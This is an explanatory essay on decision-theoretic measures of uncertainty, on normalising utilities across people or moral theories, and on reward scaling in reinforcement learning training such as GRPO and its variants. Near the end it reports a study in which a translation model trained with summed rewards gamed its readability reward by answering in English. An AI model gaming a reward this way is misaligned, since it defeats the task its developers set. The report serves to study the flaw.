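The statistician Morris DeGroot set out a theory of uncertainty that allows for this in 1962, and returned to the subject in *Changes in utility as information*. We can define the uncertainty in a decision as the amount by which learning the truth would raise expected utility. If p is the agent's probability distribution over states x, and u(d, x) is the utility of decision d in state x, the uncertainty is

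E[max u(d, x)] − max E[u(d, x)]

where E is the expectation under p and each maximum is over decisions. The first term is the expected utility of deciding after learning x, and the second is that of deciding now. The information in an observation is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty on average. Grünwald and Dawid developed the idea further in 2004, associating a generalised entropy with each decision problem.

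The table compares two such measures with Shannon's entropy for a patient who may have a disease. A student who only has to guess whether the patient has it loses 1 for a wrong answer. A doctor loses 10 for leaving the disease untreated and 1 for treating a healthy patient.

| Chance of disease | Student's uncertainty | Doctor's uncertainty | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 (9%) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
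| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The student is most uncertain at 50% and the doctor at 9%, where treating and not treating have the same expected loss. Like any value of information, both measures depend on the arbitrary unit of utility.

Shannon's entropy corresponds to a decision problem in which a forecaster announces a probability for every outcome and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the one that occurs. If the forecaster believes p but announces r, the expected score is −H(p) − KL(p‖r), which is johnswentworth's expected description length with the sign reversed, so the honest announcement r = p is best. A forecaster who believes a coin is fair but announces a 90% chance of heads expects to score 0.74 bits less than by announcing 50%. Learning the result in advance raises an honest forecaster's expected score from −H(p) to 0, so the uncertainty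 in this problem is the entropy H(p).

With three or more outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only smooth score that rewards honest reporting of beliefs and depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. José Bernardo used this result in *Expected information as expected utility* (1979) to treat a scientist's gain from an experiment as Shannon information. This result gives a good reason to measure utility in bits when the goal is to report one's beliefs, but not when it is to treat patients. The score can also be any positive multiple of the logarithm plus a constant, so even for reporting beliefs, the number of utility units per bit is not fixed.

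### What all decision makers agree on

Some comparisons of information don't depend on anyone's utilities. The statistician David Blackwell called one source more informative than another if every decision maker would prefer it in every decision problem. He proved that this holds exactly when adding noise to the first source can reproduce the second. For example, a test that is right 90% of the time is more informative than one that is right 80% of the time, because randomly flipping one in eight of the better test's results turns it into the worse one.

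However, Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and offers to reveal either its colour or whether it is a heart. The colour provides 1 bit, and the answer about hearts provides 0.81 bits. The next table shows what each is worth to two people who win £100 for answering a question about the card correctly.

| Question | Expected winnings without information | Value of knowing the colour | Value of knowing whether it is a heart |
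|---|---|---|---|
| Is it red or black? | £50 | £50 | £25 |
| Is it a heart? | £75 | £0 | £25 |

The second person should answer "no" without any information. Learning that the card is red makes "yes" and "no" equally likely, and learning that it is black only confirms the "no", so neither improves the expected winnings. The source with fewer bits is more valuable to this person. Ranking the two sources by entropy assumes the goal of the forecaster with the logarithmic score.

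### A complete ranking for investors

A complete ranking requires some restriction on what people want and what they can do. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2012), in *The Appeal of Information Transactions*, consider investors who dislike risk, share the same prior beliefs, and buy information before investing. They can make any bet whose average return under those beliefs is zero or less, so nobody has a reason to invest without new information.

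Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017), in *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases*, prove that less risk-averse investors then want information more. If one investor's aversion to risk is never greater than another's, at any levels of wealth, the first will accept every purchase of information that the second accepts. They use this to rank the purchases. One purchase is more valuable than another if, whenever somebody accepts the less valuable one, everybody with a stronger preference for information accepts the more valuable one. This produces a complete ranking, given by the index

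A = −(1/μ) ln Σ P(s) exp(−KL(p‖qₛ))

where μ is the price, p is the prior, P(s) is the probability of receiving signal s, and qₛ is the investor's updated belief after s. For a fair coin and a tip that is right 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 nats after either signal. The index is therefore 0.51 at a price of £1 and 0.26 at £2.

The index agrees with Blackwell's ordering wherever that ordering applies, but it differs sharply from entropy. It is infinite for any source that always rules out at least one possibility, because an investor can then place unlimited bets against that possibility. Knowing the colour of the card and knowing whether it is a heart therefore both have an infinite index, and both rank above a report that names the right suit 97% of the time and each wrong suit 1% of the time, although this report provides 1.76 bits, more than either.

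In an earlier paper, from 2013, the same economists derived a ranking by entropy reduction from other assumptions. They considered investors who have equal wealth and never risk ruin, and ranked each source by the highest price any of them would pay. The 97% report then comes first, the colour second and the answer about hearts third. The two complete rankings disagree because they rest on different assumptions about investors.

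The 2012 paper proves that the ranking alone doesn't determine the numbers. Requiring that doubling the price halves the index makes the index unique up to a positive constant factor. With the constant in the formula above, the index is the value of r at which an investor whose utility from wealth w is −exp(−rw) is indifferent between buying and not buying.

We can also use the index to learn about the investor. If someone with this type of utility function will pay at most £2 for the 90% tip, r must be 0.26 per pound. That maximum price therefore determines the exact shape of the investor's utility function for money, but not its scale, because multiplying the function by 20 would leave the price at £2.

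## Can normalisation make different utility functions comparable?

Multiplying an investor's utility function by 20 doesn't change what the investor buys, but it can change which option comes out best when we add that function to somebody else's. Suppose one party assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to options a, b and c, and another assigns them 1, 0 and 0. The totals are 1, 1 and 2, so c is best. We could equally well write the second party's preferences as 10, 0 and 0. The totals are then 10, 1 and 2, and a is best.

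The parties may be people, or moral theories that one person finds plausible. Someone unsure which theory is true might weight each theory's verdict by its probability and add the results, which raises the same problem. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with two forms of utilitarianism, one that ranks populations by total wellbeing and one that ranks them by average wellbeing. If we assume that the stakes are the same on both views in worlds with one person, the total view decides almost every real question about population, because billions of people are involved. If we instead assume this for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view decides almost every question.

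### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* gives an argument for adding utilities. His theorem assumes that every person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that society's preferences do too, and that society respects any preference or indifference that everybody shares. Under these assumptions, society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

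To see why, set everyone's utility, and society's, to 0 at some baseline. Compare an outcome in which only Ann gains one unit, one in which only Ben does, and one in which both do. An even gamble between the first two gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 1/2 each, and so does an even gamble between the joint gain and the baseline. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between these gambles, so society must be indifferent too. Society's utility for the joint gain therefore equals the sum of its utilities for the two separate gains.

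However, Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the theorem doesn't identify the weights. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 20 and divide his weight by 20, society's preferences stay the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. The same problem applies to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which cites Harsanyi to justify adding users' utilities when training language models.

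Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities measure well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* by denying that "well-being" has an independent, precise quantitative meaning that the utilities must match.

### Range, max-mean and variance

Normalisation methods set the unit by making some statistic of utility equal for all parties. Range normalisation divides each party's utilities by the difference between its best and worst options. Max-mean normalisation divides them by the difference between the best option and the average one. Variance normalisation divides them by their standard deviation, so every party's utilities have a variance of 1. Mean-difference normalisation divides them by the average gap in utility between two options drawn at random.

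None of these methods needs to fix the zero, because adding a constant to one party's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount. For each method, the next table compares the first party's gain from choosing c instead of a with the second party's loss.

| Method | First party's gain | Second party's loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | a and c tie |
| Max-mean | 2 | 1.5 | c |
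| Variance | 2.45 | 2.12 | c |
| Mean difference | 2.25 | 2.25 | a and c tie |

Economists call a sum of range-normalised utilities relative utilitarianism, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists several sets of axioms that lead to it. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong finds max-mean normalisation the most attractive because an agent's job is, in a sense, to move the world from a random result to the best one. The difference between the best and mean utilities is also how much an agent would gain by learning its own utility function, if it would otherwise choose at random.

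### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues judge the methods by how well they give theories "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. They first test the methods on simple cases. Suppose one theory assigns a value of 10 to nine options and 0 to the tenth, and another assigns 0 to the first nine and 10 to the tenth. The theories are mirror images, so they should count equally. But the best option exceeds the mean by 1 in the first theory and by 9 in the second, so max-mean normalisation gives the first theory nine times as much weight as the second.

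Range normalisation treats these two theories alike but fails in another case. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that classes every act as either permissible or forbidden, and it forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges, the difference between lying and not lying under absolutism is as large as the difference between the best and worst possible worlds under utilitarianism. Range normalisation therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

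Variance normalisation gives less weight to theories that put most options at one of two extremes, so it reduces the absolutist's influence. The size of the reduction depends on how common forbidden acts are. If half of all options are forbidden, a forbidden act is 2 standard deviations worse than a permissible one. If only one option in a million is forbidden, it is 1,000 standard deviations worse, and the absolutist can again outweigh almost everything.

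MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments. The first represents a utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. Functions that rate all options equally lie on a straight line and have no influence on a choice, so a function's distance from that line can measure its influence. The nearest point on the line to (0, 1, 2) is (1, 1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. For (1, 0, 0), the nearest point is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), at a distance of 0.82. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so equalising the distances also equalises the variances.

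This argument relies on Euclidean distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. If we add up the differences, it supports equalising the average distance from the median option. MacAskill and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right choice, though it is the only distance in the family that treats all directions alike.

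Their second argument uses the idea of voting power. A tiny increase in credence in one theory can reverse a choice between two options only if the other theories leave them almost tied. If we know nothing about the other theories, the chance of this is proportional to the gap in value between the options according to the first theory. Giving every theory the same chance of changing a decision therefore means equalising the average gap, as mean-difference normalisation does. But a reversal also matters more, according to the theory, when the gap is large. The chance multiplied by the gap is proportional to the squared gap, whose average is proportional to the variance. MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to equalise this product, and tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is best.

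Armstrong, who had worked on the problem with all three of them, was less satisfied. He wrote that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they found no method that was clearly superior in every way. He was surprised that range normalisation, which he called the dumbest method, had the best formal properties.

Irrelevant information can change how variance normalisation scales a party's utilities. Suppose an agent will see a distant star that may be slightly redder or bluer than expected. No party cares about the colour, but the agent's possible plans now include some that do one thing if the star is red and another if it is blue. If everything a party cares about depends on what the agent does after seeing the star, the value of a random plan becomes an average over two independent choices. This halves its variance, so variance normalisation multiplies that party's utilities by 1.41.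 A party that cares only about other decisions gets no such increase. The best, worst and mean values of the plans stay the same, so range and max-mean normalisation are unaffected.

### Which options should the scale cover?

A method can set the scale separately for each decision or once for all possible decisions. Peitler and Schlag describe an example that favours including outcomes beyond the available options. Four of five kindergarten children would get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth child would die under x and be cured under y. If the scale covers only x and y, the difference between them is set to 1 for every child, and x wins by four to one. If the scale also covers possible outcomes in which the other four children die, an extra toy is a tiny part of each of their ranges, and y wins.

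Setting the scale separately for each decision can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a person has 40% credence in a theory that gives options A, B and C values of 0, 1 and 2, 30% in one that gives them 2, 0 and 1, and 30% in one that gives them 1, 2 and 0. When only two options are available, normalisation makes the gap between them the same size in every theory, so the person picks the option favoured by theories with more total credence. They pick B over A (70%), C over B (70%) and A over C (60%). MacAskill and colleagues use this example to argue against scales that change with the decision.

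Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that such scales can lead to a plan that is worse than an alternative according to every theory. Suppose two theories are equally credible, and news is about to raise the credence of one of them to 60%. The person will then choose between an option worth 4 according to both theories and one worth 5 according to the favoured theory and 1 according to the other. With two options, the gap between them again counts equally for each theory, so the person picks the second, which is better according to the more credible theory. If a theory is true, the news has a 60% chance of favouring it, so according to that theory the plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the first option would be worth 4.

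A single scale for the whole problem avoids this result. Both theories' values then run from 1 to 5, so a loss of 3 outweighs a gain of 1. Gustafsson objects that the choice after the news would then depend on options that are no longer available. Extending the scale to all conceivable options creates a different difficulty. There could always be more happy people, so total utilitarianism has no best option and its range is infinite.

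Even a finite range depends on the most extreme options, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. If we add an option d, with a utility of −2 for the first of our two parties and 0 for the second, the first party's range doubles from 2 to 4. Its normalised gain from choosing c instead of a falls from 1 to 1/2, while the second party's normalised loss is still 1, so a wins instead of tying with c.

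### How many times does an option count?

Variance normalisation is less sensitive to a single extreme option, but it depends on the number of options of each kind. Suppose we count c as four separate options, so that a, b and c have weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 instead of 1/3 each. The first party's gain from c is now 2.62 and the second party's loss is 2.68, so a wins instead of c. Range normalisation still gives a tie. Max-mean normalisation shifts towards c, with a gain of 4 and a loss of 1.2.

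The next table shows variance normalisation with several sets of weights. The second row is the agent's habit from the first section.

| Weights of a, b and c | First party's gain from c over a | Second party's loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.45 | 2.12 | c |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.41 | 2.00 | c |
| 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | a and c tie |
| 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 2.62 | 2.68 | a |

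If b has any weight, c wins exactly when its weight is less than three times a's. The utilities are the same in every row, so the choice depends on a measure over options, and the parties' preferences don't determine that measure.

Peitler and Schlag propose axioms that rule this out. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some gamble over that set. Under one of their axioms, removing comparable options from the menu doesn't change how society ranks the rest. Extra copies of c are comparable, so they can't affect that ranking, but d is not comparable, because the first party finds it worse than every other option. This axiom leads to range normalisation over the menu when combined with Harsanyi's assumptions, equal treatment of persons, and a ban on using preferences about unavailable options. A similar set of axioms leads to range normalisation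 over all possible options.

Anyone who keeps variance normalisation has to justify a measure. MacAskill and colleagues reject the decision-maker's current credences about which options will arise, because the scale would shift every time the person learned something. They propose the person's "fundamental prior" instead, meaning the credences they would have before any evidence. If c turns out to have four versions, they share its prior weight, so the variance stays the same.

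Gustafsson replies that splitting an option is different from adding one. If three more options that every party values exactly as much as c become available, their weights add to c's, and the choice may still change. He also doubts that what someone should do now depends on the priors they once had. Following the economist Marcus Pivato, he calls the measure an ad hoc addition that the theory needs in order to work.

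Information theory offers measures that look less arbitrary. The maximum-entropy distribution is uniform, so c wins if we list it once, but a wins if we list c four times. Armstrong mentions a measure based on the complexity of a plan. If each extra bit of description halves an option's weight, as in the prior beliefs of knowledge-seeking agents, c wins unless the description of a is longer by at least log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. Changing the programming language can easily alter the difference by more than that.

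Another suggestion, from a commenter on Armstrong's post, is to pick a theory at random and take its favourite policy. This gives a and c a weight of 1/2 each, and they tie under every method in the first table. This method avoids counting options, but it makes each theory's scale depend on what the other theories favour.

Variance normalisation can also be described in terms of information. When the temperature τ is high, the noisy-choice formula moves an agent away from its reference distribution by about Var(u)/(2τ²) nats, where Var(u) is the variance of its utilities under that distribution. If we choose temperatures that move every party by the same small number of nats, and divide each party's utilities by its temperature, all parties end up with almost equal variances. This gives "equal say" a meaning in nats, but it still needs a reference distribution, and it no longer matches variance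 normalisation when the number of nats is larger. For example, with equal reference probabilities and 0.266 nats for each party, the first party's gain from c over a is 2 and the second's loss is 1.50, which favours c more strongly than equal variances do.

Some proposals avoid statistics and set the unit using something the parties share, as just-noticeable differences do for people. *Quantifying Inefficiency* cites work by Fleurbaey and Zuber that makes an extra unit of consumption count equally for everyone at a poverty line. For moral theories, one commenter on Armstrong's post suggested making a dollar worth the same under each, but admitted that this goes wrong for theories that place little value on dollars, because it magnifies everything else that matters under them. Tarsney compares only theories that have enough principles in common to supply a unit. These methods don't depend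 on how we list the options, but somebody has to judge that the shared item matters equally.

### Multiplying instead of adding

If we multiply the parties' utilities instead of adding them, we don't need a common unit. Doubling one party's numbers doubles every product, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. *GTAlign* (2025) uses a related product, the user's welfare multiplied by the language model's, as a training reward.

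Suppose that without an agreement, each of our two parties would get only the utility of its worst option. The product of their gains is then 0 for a, b and c, because each option leaves one party with no gain. The parties can also agree on a gamble that gives c with probability p and otherwise a. Their expected gains are then 2p and 1 − p, and the product 2p(1 − p) is highest at p = 1/2, so they toss a coin to choose between a and c. Multiplying the first party's utilities by 20 or counting c four times does not change this result.

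The choice of zero does make a difference. If the parties would get b without an agreement, the first party already has a utility of 1, so the gains are 2p − 1 and 1 − p. Their product is highest at p = 3/4. The first party therefore does better if it can threaten to impose b. People who bargain often have a real fallback like this, but it is less clear what the fallback would be if the parties were moral theories.

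*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) prefers bargaining solutions to normalising and adding, partly because Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. Peitler and Schlag object that no social preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms ranks Nash's solution first. For example, the coin toss has a product of 1/2, while a and c each have a product of 0. But if society is indifferent between a and c, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between either one and any gamble on them. One can reply that the toss is fairer because it gives each party a chance, but then society no longer ranks gambles by expected utility.

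The outcome that maximises the product still maximises a weighted sum, in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain at that outcome. The coin toss gives gains of 1 and 1/2, so the weights are 1 and 2, the same ratio as under range normalisation. Armstrong therefore classes Nash's solution as a collective normalisation, in which each party's scale depends on the other parties' preferences.

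When the parties are theories in which we have different credences, we can raise each theory's utility to the power of our credence in it and multiply the results, which gives the geometric expectation. With 60% credence in the first party's theory and 40% in the second's, and each theory's worst option set to 0, the product is (2p)^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4. It is highest at p = 0.6, so the chance of getting c equals the credence in the theory that favours it. Kelly betting uses the same mathematics, and the best stakes there equal the probabilities.

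A single agent can also rank gambles by their geometric expectation. To calculate it, we raise each outcome's utility to the power of its probability and multiply the results. An even gamble between utilities of 1 and 4 has a geometric expectation of 2, the same as a certain 2. If we multiply the utilities by 20, both are worth 40. If we add 10 instead, the gamble is worth about 12.4 and the certain outcome 12, so the agent prefers the gamble. The rule also fails when some utilities are negative, and it gives any gamble with a chance of zero utility the same value as a certain zero.

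Maximising the geometric expectation is attractive mainly because it makes an agent cautious about ruin. Suppose an agent is offered a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth, as good as ours, and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. If it counts each Earth as one unit and maximises expected utility, it accepts, because 1.02 is more than 1. If it maximises the geometric expectation, it refuses, because that expectation is 0. But if there are 99 other planets as good as ours that the gamble can't affect, the geometric agent compares 101^0.51 × 99^0.49, or about 100.015, with 100, and accepts. Its decision about the Earth would therefore depend on whether astronomers had found other good planets, even though the gamble can't affect them.

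The geometric expectation also ranks gambles as the expected logarithm of utility does. The logarithm is not a positive affine transformation, so the geometric expectation misrepresents the agent's attitudes to gambles if the original utilities already represented them. The agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c is indifferent between b and an even gamble on a and c, but the geometric expectation is 1 for b and 0 for the gamble.

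## How does the scale of reward change what a learning system does?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase its reward, which serves as its utility. The standard model of its task is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system's state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is at most 1. The optimal policy has the highest expected return.

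Multiplying every reward by 20 multiplies the expected return of every policy by 20, so the same policy remains optimal. Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is optimal. Suppose a robot can finish its task in one step for a reward of 1, or wander for three steps with no reward and then stop. With γ = 1, adding 1 to every reward raises the return for finishing from 1 to 2 and the return for wandering from 0 to 3. Wandering becomes optimal because it takes more steps, and the constant is added at each one. If episodes never end and γ is below 1, the constant adds the same amount to every return, so the optimal policy stays the same.

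### Fixed units in training

Although the optimal policy doesn't depend on the unit of reward, the path that training takes does. Many training methods change the policy's parameters after each action by

learning rate × advantage × ∇ log π(action)

The advantage is the amount by which the reward exceeds a baseline, such as the average reward. The last factor is the direction that makes the action more probable.

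Suppose a policy chooses x or y with equal probability, its only parameter is the log-odds of y, and the learning rate is 0.1. It tries y, the worse option, and by luck gets an advantage of 1. The update raises the chance of y to 51%. If all rewards were 20 times as large, the same luck would raise it to 73%, and if they were 100 times as large, to 99.3%. The policy would then hardly ever try x again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish, although in theory subtracting a baseline is enough.

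Dividing the learning rate by 20 would cancel the effect of the larger rewards. Adam, a widely used optimiser, does something similar automatically by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels a constant factor on all rewards, but not differences in scale between tasks.

Many systems also cap the size of the gradient. With a cap of 1, a gradient of 0.5 is unaffected. Multiplying all rewards by 20 raises that gradient to 10, and the cap cuts it to 1, so the update doubles instead of growing by a factor of 20. An update that was already at the cap doesn't grow at all.

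With an entropy bonus, the scale of reward changes the optimal policy itself. Developers often add the policy's entropy, multiplied by a fixed temperature, to the reward so that the system keeps trying different actions. The best policy then follows the noisy-choice formula with equal reference probabilities, so scaling up the rewards makes its choices less random.

### Clipping, PopArt and a tuned temperature

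DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing agent clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that it could use one learning rate for games with very different scores. But clipping isn't an affine transformation. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, and after clipping both are worth 1.

PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues published in 2016, rescales instead of clipping. It normalises the returns a network learns to predict, using running estimates of their mean and spread. Whenever these estimates change, it adjusts the network's last layer so the predictions stay the same in the original units.

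Soft actor-critic, introduced in 2018, adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The weight on that bonus, called the temperature, was fixed at first, so developers had to tune the scale of reward for each task. A later version fixes a target for the entropy and adjusts the temperature to meet it. With a target of 0.83 nats, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce a temperature of 1, while rewards of 0, 20 and 40 produce a temperature of 20 and the same policy. Developers still have to choose the target, and scaling up all the rewards together doesn't make the system more likely to choose the best action. The same is true of an agent with a fixed capacity for information.

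### Group-relative policy optimisation

Developers of reasoning models often use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers each question several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of answer i is

(Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If nine of ten answers are correct, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A correct answer therefore scores 0.1/0.3 = +0.33 and the wrong one scores −0.9/0.3 = −3. These scores would be the same if correct answers earned 50 and wrong ones 10. (In practice, GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance isn't exact.)

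Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, the update for a question is that standard deviation multiplied by a contrast. The contrast is the average direction that favours the correct answers minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation.

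| Success rate | Score of a success | Score of a failure | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 99% | +0.10 | −9.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that dividing by the standard deviation gives questions that are very easy or very hard for the model more weight than they would have without the division, because their standard deviations are small. They call this a difficulty bias. As the table shows, questions with a 50% success rate have the largest multiplier with or without the division, but a question with a 90% success rate gets 60% of that maximum under GRPO and 36% without the division.

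### What the division optimises

The division changes only the size of the update within a single question, but it changes the goal across questions because each question gets its own unit, as each person does under variance normalisation. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several training methods increase the average of some function of the success rate p. The table shows the weight each method gives to a small improvement in p, relative to the same improvement on a question with a 50% success rate.

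| Method | Approximate objective | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train only on correct answers | log p | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Divide by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.78 | 1 | 2.78 |

Two of these objectives appeared in earlier sections. Log p is the negative of the surprisal of a correct answer, and the last objective is the log-odds of a correct answer.

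Suppose training can raise either one question's success rate from 50% to 60% or another's from 90% to 98%. The first adds more correct answers, but it adds 0.20 to GRPO's objective while the second adds 0.36, so GRPO favours the second.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They also think the choice may matter little. All four objectives have the same optimum if there is only one question, or if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly. They lead to different results when improving on one question makes the model worse on another, or when training stops early.

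### The fix and the replies

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose "GRPO Done Right", or Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this is the same as comparing each answer with the average of the others, up to a constant factor. For groups of eight, the factor is 8/7, which a small change in the learning rate can offset.

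Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of each answer, which had made the penalty per word smaller for long wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested both changes together by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after rewards began to level off. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. Removing the division by length is the more likely cause of this improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

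Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They show that the variance of a question's rewards limits the curvature of its success rate as a function of the model's parameters. Training can safely take larger steps where the curvature is low, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger there. Their bound on the speed of convergence is better with the division if the standard deviation averages less than 0.4, which is its value at a success rate of 20% or 80%. The proof assumes that each question has a single correct answer and that updates for different questions don't interfere. In their experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion they found no statistically significant difference.

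Bay and Yearick calculated how much the division would shift training on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for a Llama model. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update, compared with 13.9% without the division. In a simulation with eight answers per problem, the difference was smaller, 17.0% compared with 14.3%. The answers to such problems are often all right or all wrong, and a group like that produces no update, whatever the scale of the rewards.

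The simulation used 6,000 artificial questions, each with a single adjustable parameter, instead of a language model. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the questions had an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of GRPO's lead may simply come from larger updates. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 1/2, so dividing by it, as GRPO does, at least doubles every update unless the learning rate is adjusted.

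Small groups also distort the scores. If the model answers each question only twice, a group produces an update only when one answer is right and the other wrong, and the scores are then always +1 and −1. But on a question with a 10% success rate, the right answer should score +3. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more generally that successes on hard questions score too low on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

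With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can hide how much the answers differ. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups the same scores, −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the second group's differences may be mostly noise. In a test with graded rewards, training improved faster when a fixed factor of 6, itself a choice of scale, replaced the division.

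Another option is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions. All the questions in a batch then share a unit, so their relative weights don't change. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks, finds this more robust than dividing by each group's own standard deviation. Larger tests found less difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports similar performance for division by group, division by batch and no division, and adopts division by batch as marginally better. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, finds no significant difference and normalises over small batches. DeepSeek itself dropped the division in its V3.2 model, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

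### Several rewards at once

The choice matters more when a model has several rewards, such as one for accuracy and another for style. The usual practice is to add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the larger variance then dominates. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO instead normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

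We can apply this to the two parties from the previous section by treating their utilities as rewards for three answers, a, b and c. The first party's rewards are 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. The second party's are 1, 0 and 0, or 10, 0 and 0 in different units.

| Order of steps | Second reward | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | 1, 0, 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | 10, 0, 0 | 1.41 | −0.83 | −0.58 |
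| Normalise, then add (MO-GRPO) | Either | 0.19 | −0.71 | 0.52 |

Changing the unit of the second reward makes GRPO favour a instead of c but has no effect on MO-GRPO.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the methods on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, a small Llama model learned to raise its readability score by answering in simple English. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO and 14.7% before training.

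Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers added to the reward a large penalty for output in the wrong language, which cut its share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. Another variant, which estimated each reward's mean and variance in advance and kept them fixed, also avoided the failure in Japanese. The researchers conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for each group, but note that fixed statistics can fail on texts from other domains.

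Equal influence isn't always desirable. Ichihara and colleagues note that safety and style, for example, may deserve different weights. Normalisation can also leave a model with little to learn when rewards conflict. In a test that combined a general quality score with a reward for keeping to a target length, MO-GRPO barely changed a Llama model, whose quality score was 5.26 before training and 5.28 after. The researchers consider this the right result, though it could equally be described as the two rewards cancelling each other out.

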